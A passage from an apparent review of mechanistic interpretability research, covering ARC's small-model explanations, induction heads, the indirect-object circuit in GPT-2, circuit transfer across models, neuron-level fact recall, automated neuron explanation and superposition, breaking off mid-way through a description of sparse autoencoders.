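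ARC takes the unusual approach of treating an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy, deduced from the weights rather than extrapolated from tests on random inputs. ARC judges the estimate in two ways.

One test compares a deductive method with random sampling, and requires it to be at least as accurate given the same amount of computation. This is hard because sampling is accurate even with little computation. Running the 432-parameter model on a thousand random inputs would usually give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and would take only around three million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. A single deductive estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered models.

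The other test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much remains unexplained. A yes-or-no check whose two outcomes were equally likely counts as one bit. ARC adds up the bits for all the checks in the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model.

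The 10-parameter model reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and must give the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It updates its two neurons after each number. In an ideal version that ARC built by hand, one neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for x₀ − x₁. If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the model picks the first position.

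The trained model only approximates this. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the plane the input falls in. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the model answers correctly. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes, so the coefficients there need to be almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

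The model therefore changes its answer along a line very slightly off the correct one, and it errs only on inputs that fall in between. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The error rate is then about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of tests to reach the same precision. The explanation costs about 40 bits:

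| Check | Cost |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions | 22 bits |

ARC thinks training plausibly needed about this much optimisation, because it probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but nobody measured the figure directly.

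Checking regions one by one becomes impractical for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the list's length. For the 32-parameter model, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the work. Its estimates roughly matched sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this model, but it learned enough to build one by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

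The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC could explain five of the neurons. One approximately holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others do similar calculations that leave out a different recent number. These quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum, while leaving out any other number doesn't change the maximum. In the list 4, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron model by hand that reaches 99% accuracy.

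The analysis stops there for three reasons. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected, with no small group that ARC could study separately. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built model, so it doesn't know whether the trained model uses the same method throughout. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors are more significant in the more complex neurons. ARC has working ideas about parts of the model but cannot derive the 95.3% from them.

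ARC challenged other researchers to produce an estimate for this model that matches sampling. Volunteers have since posted partial explanations of more of the model's neurons, but by 12 November 2026 ARC had not announced a solution on its blog.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to explain. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights as this model, yet Nanda and colleagues describe it as fully reverse-engineered. This is partly because its task has a neat solution and a single type of formula describes most of its neurons. The two groups also mean different things by understanding. Nanda and colleagues checked their formulas by running the network, while ARC wants to work out its model's accuracy without running it.

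ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) supports this. It describes a method that estimates the average output of untrained networks, whose weights are random, by passing an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or roughly 330,000 weights, the method beat sampling, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. It relies on random weights to keep the activations close to a normal distribution. Training creates specific dependencies that break this assumption, so the method would have to be adapted to track them.

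Depth is also a problem, even in untrained networks. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest in 2026 to improve such estimates. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best first-phase methods for untrained 32-layer networks tended to be variations of sampling. One ARC researcher wrote that year that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate.

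### Is ARC's standard too strict?

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that some of what a network does cannot and should not be explained, such as why "Obama" follows "Barack". But if an explanation can assume some regularities, ARC needs a rule for which ones. Otherwise, it could also assume that a model always behaves well, which is what the explanation was supposed to establish. Matolcsi also doubted that anyone knew how to divide limited effort among the many things a large model does.

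ARC replied in 2026 that it now separates facts about the data from the model's computation. It would learn the facts from examples, preferring simple facts, and explain all of the computation. ARC could then assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", but not that "this model behaves well", because that assumption is about as complicated as the model itself. The reply makes the goal clearer but also more ambitious. It doesn't affect the AlgZoo models, because their inputs come from a known distribution. Unexplained facts about the world therefore cannot account for ARC's difficulties with the 432-parameter model.

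The standard also gives little credit for partial success. An account that correctly describes a model's main mechanism, but not its exact error rate, might fail the comparison with sampling and still help an engineer fix a fault. ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so fully understanding these small models is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. That seems right, but partial explanations of language models could still be useful in the meantime.

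An explanation that meets the standard might also be too hard for people to follow. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as long and as incomprehensible to humans as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. ARC could therefore succeed without achieving what most interpretability researchers want. Its executive director estimated in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

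### Arithmetic in language models

Addition is a direct test of whether lessons from toy models carry over, because language models learn it as a small part of a much larger task. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for overall size with circles of several periods, including 10 and 100. They proposed that the models add by using a version of the Clock to turn the two inputs' helices into the answer's helix. Interventions on the models' activations supported this account.

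This is one of the better cases of transfer from a toy model, since a mechanism first described in a network with 226,000 weights helped to explain networks tens of thousands of times larger. The transfer was only partial, because the larger networks use periods of 10 and 100, which clearly relate to decimal notation, and the toy network's frequencies have no special connection to it. The toy model gave researchers a reason to look for circles, but they could not have predicted from it which circles they would find or that there would also be a line.

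By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm. They identified a circuit responsible for most of the arithmetic in these models and examined its most important neurons one by one. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple heuristic, such as raising the probability of suitable answers when one of the inputs lay in a certain range.

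The two accounts may partly describe the same computation at different levels. When a model adds 47 and 38, a neuron that follows a wave with period 10 in the sum could respond most strongly to sums ending in 5, which looks like a heuristic about last digits. Another neuron that follows a slower wave, or the straight part of the helix, could respond to sums in the eighties, and together the two neurons would favour 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to individual neurons with helices, so a neuron can fit both descriptions.

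However, they make different predictions. If the models apply one general rule, its accuracy should depend mainly on how precisely they represent the numbers, and the same few waves should predict how most of the neurons respond to untested pairs of numbers. If the models rely on separate heuristics, errors should cluster where few heuristics apply, and explaining some of the neurons would not help much to explain the others. Researchers could test this by fitting the helix on some pairs and predicting both the neurons' responses and the models' mistakes on the rest.

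## Do attention-head circuits hold in larger models and on wider inputs?

Some of the clearest early successes in interpreting language models involved attention heads, so they are a good place to check whether an explanation holds outside the setting where researchers found it. The two main test cases have been the induction circuit, first worked out in two-layer toy models, and the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names.

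### How an induction head completes a pattern

Suppose a text contains the token sequence A B … A. As in the "Mr Dursley" example, a previous-token head in an early layer records at B that the previous token was A. The induction head computes a key at B from that record and a query at the second A from the current token. The key and query match because both represent A, so the head attends mostly to B and copies it, which raises B's score as the next token.

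One layer is not enough, because an attention score depends only on what the residual stream holds at two positions, and the stream at B has no information about the preceding A until a head in an earlier layer copies it there.

Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism from the weights of their toy models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text, which they measured as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th.

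The researchers could not trace the weights in models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. When a random sequence of tokens is repeated, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time, and make the model more likely to predict it. Researchers can apply this definition to any model, but a head can meet it without using the mechanism above. In GPT-2, for example, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

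### The evidence by model size

The study covered 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It offered six lines of evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning, and the researchers rated the strength of each:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
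| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Some induction heads do more abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility only |
| The weights explain the effect | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy |

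The first line of evidence is a sudden change early in training. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the measure of in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period in every model with more than one layer, while one-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. However, something else that formed at the same time could have caused the rise.

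To test this, the researchers let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than without this change. The strongest evidence came from ablations, which showed that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. The researchers did not ablate the full-scale models, partly because the computation needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than model size.

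For the large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples instead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that met the definition of induction heads and also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another head matched lines of text that followed the same template, placing about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines. They acknowledged that a few examples could not show what share of in-context learning such heads perform. The alternative they found most convincing was that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form in the same period and contribute more to in-context learning.

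### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Evidence for a version of that alternative came three years later. In-context learning often refers to few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two types of attention heads that might be responsible for few-shot learning, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

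A function-vector head carries information about which task the prompt demonstrates. To find such heads, researchers record each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as a list of ten words, each followed by its opposite. They then insert this average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries this information.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of each kind and found no overlap in seven of the models and 5–15% in the others. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, which probably misled earlier studies. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But when the researchers kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as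 little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between these two effects was wider in larger models, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two kinds mattered about equally.

This is consistent with what Olsson and colleagues found on their own measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed that difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues chose this measure because it was general, and warned that it did not isolate specific behaviours. Induction heads therefore still contribute to something in large models, but the small models were a poor guide to how much they matter for few-shot learning. Induction heads may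 matter more during training, because many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and the reverse never happened.

### The indirect-object circuit

The second test case began with *Interpretability in the Wild*, which examined how a trained language model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In 99.3% of them, the model gives the correct name (here "Mary") a higher probability than the repeated name. A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

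The researchers worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They replaced what one head sends along a chosen route with what it sends on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. The resulting circuit has 26 heads:

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
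| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

An induction head at the second "John" would ordinarily promote "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, other heads instead use its output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. A researcher who finds an induction head in a new model therefore cannot assume that it serves to continue repeated text.

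To measure the circuit's faithfulness, the researchers compared the scores the model gives the two names. In the full model, "Mary" scores 3.56 higher on average. When they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, 87% of that difference remained. They left every MLP layer working, so the 87% reflects those layers as well as the circuit's 26 heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

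The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they removed all three name movers, but the lead fell by only 5%. Eight backup heads had taken over the copying, some of which had behaved quite differently before the removal. The researchers suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

A faithful circuit can therefore still omit parts that the model uses. The researchers checked for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results agreed when the researchers removed random groups or whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed its strictest test in the same model where they had discovered it. When they searched for the most damaging groups of heads to remove, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 on some of them, or 87% of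 the original lead.

### Transfer to a 70-billion-parameter model

In a first look at GPT-2 medium, which is about three times larger than GPT-2 small, few heads affected the output directly, as in the smaller model. But some of those heads attended to neither name. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of analysis to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads.

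They studied multiple-choice questions, a task that smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing among four options would, compared with 68% for the large one. On six topics where the large model performed well, they studied only how it gets from the answer to the letter that labels it, not how it finds the answer.

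They found 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that accounted for 80% of the combined positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into another recovered almost all of the model's performance. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output, much as name movers copy names. The 45 components were the last stages of the circuit, and the researchers had only preliminary evidence about the earlier ones.

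It was harder to establish how these heads recognise the correct letter. On normal questions, the researchers could compress each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and these dimensions seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third item". This explanation held only partly when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, though heads that relied only on position should have treated them the same way. It is also unexplained why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

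Researchers could thus use tools developed on small models to find the important heads in Chinchilla, which is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but they could not fully explain what the heads computed. Chinchilla is still the largest model in any of these tests, though it is much smaller than the largest open models of late 2026.

### Transfer across tasks, training and random starts

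A circuit might also carry over from one task to another within a model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the indirect-object task with one in which the prompt describes three coloured objects and the model has to give the colour of one. The two circuits shared most of their components, although the tasks look different. Both tasks require the model to select an item from the prompt and copy it, so heads that select and copy would be useful in each. The explanation of the indirect-object circuit is therefore useful for more than one type of sentence, but two tasks with such similar structure are a narrow sample.

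In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether findings about circuits transfer across training and model size. They used the Pythia models, each of which has 154 saved snapshots from training on 300 billion tokens. At each snapshot of the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they studied four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task. For each task, they used an automatic method to search for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

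The same types of head appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, around when the models learned the tasks that use them. Later in training, individual heads often weakened or stopped performing their function, but performance held steady because other heads took over. The algorithm for the indirect-object task persisted and was similar across model sizes, although larger models tended to have larger circuits.

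Copy-suppression heads lower the scores of names that are already likely. In GPT-2 small they lower the correct name's score, but in Pythia they mostly lower the wrong one's and so help. Two circuits can therefore count as the same algorithm even when one type of head has opposite effects on the answer. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that even small models can do and that earlier researchers had already explained in other models, so they knew what to look for. The findings might not transfer as well on harder tasks.

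Even retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change where a component forms. The previous-token heads that Trott studied formed at a consistent time, but their location varied. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, so a researcher would still have to search for them in each new model.

### Differences in attention design

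GPT-2 and Pythia give every attention head its own keys and values, whereas most current models share them among several heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested whether this changes the circuits by comparing three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most damaging, until performance had fallen by 80%:

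| Model | Heads removed, indirect-object task | Heads removed, induction task |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 |

The contrast was even larger for recalling facts. On facts that all the models in a family knew, the two larger Pythia models needed 50 and 93 removals, while the two larger Qwen models needed one each. Venkatesh concludes that attention design is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that large models in current use may be easier to study than researchers assume.

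The conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and training methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the attention design may not be the cause. A circuit that is easy to damage is also not necessarily simple. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both facts and names are in the first layer, and every later layer depends on what the first one adds to the residual stream. Removing a head there could ruin the input to a circuit that is spread over the rest of the model. Venkatesh found that removing random heads from the middle layers did no harm, which shows that not every removal breaks the task. A better control would be to test whether removing a critical first-layer head also damages unrelated abilities.

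### Inputs outside the original study

A circuit can also fail within a single model, on inputs that researchers did not use to find it. The indirect-object study included a small test of this. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so the researchers predicted that repeating both names would confuse the model. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they added a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The prediction was correct, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account did not cover. The researchers also acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

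Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues ran the test systematically in small models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. They then simplified the second layer's attention head, for example by reducing its queries and keys to a few dimensions, as Lieberum and colleagues had done in Chinchilla.

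With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so a researcher who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the model. Another simplification, which made the head attend to a single position, would have led the researcher to overestimate the model, because it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Larger models trained to complete Java code showed similar gaps between the original and simplified versions on other programming languages. Details that barely affect a model's predictions on familiar inputs can therefore matter on unfamiliar ones.

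Ablations can mislead in the same way. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept only strings that are properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but they disagreed on strings such as "))((()", where the two rules conflict.

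The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed a lot. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, though this figure needs some care because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed in most models, which left little variation to correlate. Whatever the correlation, a researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns were unimportant.

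Some models contained a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar data. These models classified the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on much of the training data. A quarter of the heads of one common type also switched to a different attention pattern on the unfamiliar strings.

The study also found that models with heads whose attention followed the nesting of familiar strings were more likely to use the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. These attention patterns helped predict behaviour even where ablation showed that the heads worked against the rule. Attention patterns can therefore be useful evidence of what a model will do without causing it.

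### Several circuits for one behaviour

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit, as researchers' usual phrase "the circuit" implies. They treated GPT-2 as a network of roughly 32,500 connections between heads, MLP layers, input and output, and searched for small sets of connections that could do the indirect-object task with all the others set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

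The researchers found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the correct name every time. The sets had only 96 connections in common, or 4.1% of all the connections in either, which is close to what chance would produce. In 20 searches with the penalty, the sets averaged about 930 connections and shared 11. The same happened on eight other benchmarks. The researchers argue that these alternative circuits differ from the backup heads because the circuits are active during normal operation, without anything being removed first.

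It is less clear whether the full model uses all of these circuits. When the researchers removed the first set of connections, the remaining model's accuracy fell to about chance, even though it still contained 93% of the second set, which had scored 100% by itself. A set of connections can evidently behave differently inside the model than it does alone. An automatic search through so many connections may therefore find combinations that can do the task but that the model doesn't normally use for it.

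The smallest circuit they found has three connections, which lead from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output, and it chooses the correct name 86.7% of the time. The head has the same number as one of the two negative name movers in *Interpretability in the Wild*. No connection in the circuit controls where this head attends, so it may lower each name's score every time the name appears. If "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, "Mary" would then score higher. If so, the circuit gets the answer by a crude count that has little to do with the algorithm researchers had described.

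Fewer alternative circuits qualify when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every token. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% under the first criterion and 34% under the second. Even under the stricter criterion, the searches did not all find the same circuit.

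Two teams could also reach opposite conclusions about whether the same pair of models share a circuit, depending on how they compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of one in which most weights were zero. When they compared lists of the most important heads, the circuits overlapped heavily. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

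### Existence, location and completeness

The existence of a mechanism is the finding that best carries over to other models. Researchers have found induction heads in models from two layers to 13 billion parameters, and heads that copy a selected item to the output in GPT-2, Pythia and Chinchilla. This evidence is fairly robust because a simple behavioural test can identify such heads in a new model. It supports the prediction that a large transformer will probably contain them too, but gives little indication of how much they matter there.

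A circuit's exact location transfers poorly between models. Similar heads tend to form at similar points in training, but their layer can vary with the random initialization, and which heads do a given job can change during a single training run. Automatic methods can search each new model, so this mainly adds work for researchers who want to study or monitor a mechanism. The more serious problem is that different searches, or different ways of comparing their results, can point to different places in the same model.

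Claims that a circuit is complete have the weakest support, since the indirect-object circuit failed its strictest test before anyone tried to transfer it. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers have no definitive way to verify completeness, and that they seldom use the best-known test because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation. A high faithfulness score doesn't establish completeness either, because very different circuits can score highly and the score applies only to the inputs tested.

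Most of these results also concern behaviours in which attention heads perform much of the computation that researchers can identify. Two of the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied depend mainly on MLP layers, and for those two tasks they had no comparable set of known component types to look for.

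## What happened when researchers turned to the MLP layers?

When researchers turned to the MLP layers of language models, they had two approaches that had worked elsewhere. They could trace a behaviour back from the output through the few components that mattered, as they had done with attention heads. Or they could explain neurons one at a time, as the Circuits thread had done in InceptionV1. They made little progress with either approach in MLP layers. Much of the field then stopped using the neuron as the unit of study and tried to extract features from whole layers.

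### Tracing a fact through the neurons

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to reverse-engineer how a language model recalls facts. They studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

The researchers traced the behaviour well at the level of layers. Two early attention layers combine the parts of the athlete's name at its last token. Five MLP layers then turn the combined name into a representation from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. When the researchers removed everything else that acts on the name, the five layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

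The team could not explain what the roughly 50,000 neurons in those five layers were doing. The simplest possibility was that single neurons recognise full names. Such a neuron would respond to "Michael Jordan" far more strongly than its responses to "Michael Smith" and "Keith Jordan" would suggest. The neurons that contribute most directly to identifying the sport did respond to combinations of names, but much of this effect was already present in their inputs, so earlier neurons must have produced part of it.

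The researchers also considered a two-stage process, in which the first few layers give each full name an arbitrary code and later layers use the code to look up the athlete's sport. If so, a classifier trained on the output of the early layers should do no better than chance on athletes it had not seen. Instead, its accuracy rose steadily through those layers. The team thought there might be some truth in the idea but could neither confirm nor refute a weaker version of it. They gave up after six or seven months of full-time work.

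In hindsight, the researchers did not find the failure surprising. An athlete's sport does not follow from a general rule, and neither does "Obama" after "Barack". The model therefore has to store each fact separately, and nothing in training particularly favours storing them in a way that people can read. The researchers had the same difficulty with small networks they trained to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers.

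The researchers took the result as meaningful evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model. They also argued that doing so might be unnecessary. If the five layers work as a lookup table, one can treat them as a single unit, check its output, and study how later layers use that output.

Neither the failure nor the curve detectors came from a random sample of neurons. The team deliberately took a hard case, choosing to study facts partly because they expected the model to store them in a compressed and tangled form. MLP neurons can be quite readable when the task follows a rule, as in the modular addition network. But language models store a great many facts, and the usual method of tracing a few important components backwards fails when thousands of neurons each contribute a little.

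### Explaining every neuron automatically

Explaining neurons by hand is slow, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Because the study covered every neuron, it avoided the selection problem that affects most of the early work.

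GPT-4 received the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote a short explanation, such as "references to dates". A second copy of GPT-4 received only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation would score 1.

Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a review of this research, reports that scores fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply as the explained model grew. In layer 10, the average was 0.147, even when the test included the passages that activated each neuron most.

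The model writing the explanations was part of the problem, since scores rose with its ability and GPT-4 still did worse than people. But the results also suggested that neurons were the wrong unit to explain. Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions in activation space that were easier to explain, starting from random directions and adjusting them to raise the score. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the search optimised the same score that the researchers reported, but it shows that explainable directions existed in a layer where most neurons scored badly.

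Even high-scoring explanations were less reliable than their scores suggested. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons responded to all the text that matched their explanations, and to nothing else. Among the 0.6% of neurons with the best explanations, precision was only 0.64, so more than a third of the positive cases were false. When the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no evidence of the causal role that the explanations implied.

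### The toy model of superposition

By then researchers had a theory of why neurons were so hard to explain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store more features than they had dimensions. The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and then tries to recover the original:

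h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

loss = sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs

A network may have five features to represent but only two dimensions. If the features are nearly always present, the network gives each of the two most important features its own dimension and does not represent the other three. If the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, it represents all five. When these sparse features are equally important and equally sparse, their directions form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart.

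Because the directions overlap, each feature partly activates its neighbours. If every direction has length 1 and b is zero, the network recovers the following values:

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the errors are small. The network can remove them by making b slightly negative and the directions slightly longer, but it then underestimates weak features. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the result is badly wrong because the network gives its largest value to feature 2, which is absent. Such errors are rare when features are sparse. If each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 2% of inputs, so storing three extra features is worth an occasional large error.

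The network needs the ReLU for this because, without it, the negative overlaps would also cause errors, and storing extra features would never help. Elhage and colleagues also found that as they varied a feature's sparsity and importance, the feature switched abruptly between being ignored, sharing dimensions and having its own dimension. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons computed the absolute values of more than 40 sparse features, so superposition can also support some computation.

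The researchers thought that superposition probably occurs in real networks, but were much less sure that the geometric shapes do. Some neurons in the toy model responded strongly to a single feature and weakly to several others, as many neurons in language models seem to do. This similarity is consistent with superposition in language models but doesn't establish it, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

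*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described one way that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even when nothing is in superposition. Suppose that a text always contains exactly one of four equally likely features, and each feature calls for a different next token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

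The toy model nevertheless changed what researchers did with large models. Elhage and colleagues had suggested two approaches: training networks without superposition, or recovering features from an ordinary network after training. Bricken and colleagues tried the first by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, for the reason in the example above. They then concentrated on the second.

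### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that later revealed the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, has many more features to choose from than the list of activations it rewrites has numbers. For an activation list x, the SAE computes how active each feature is and then adds up the features' directions:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

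Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

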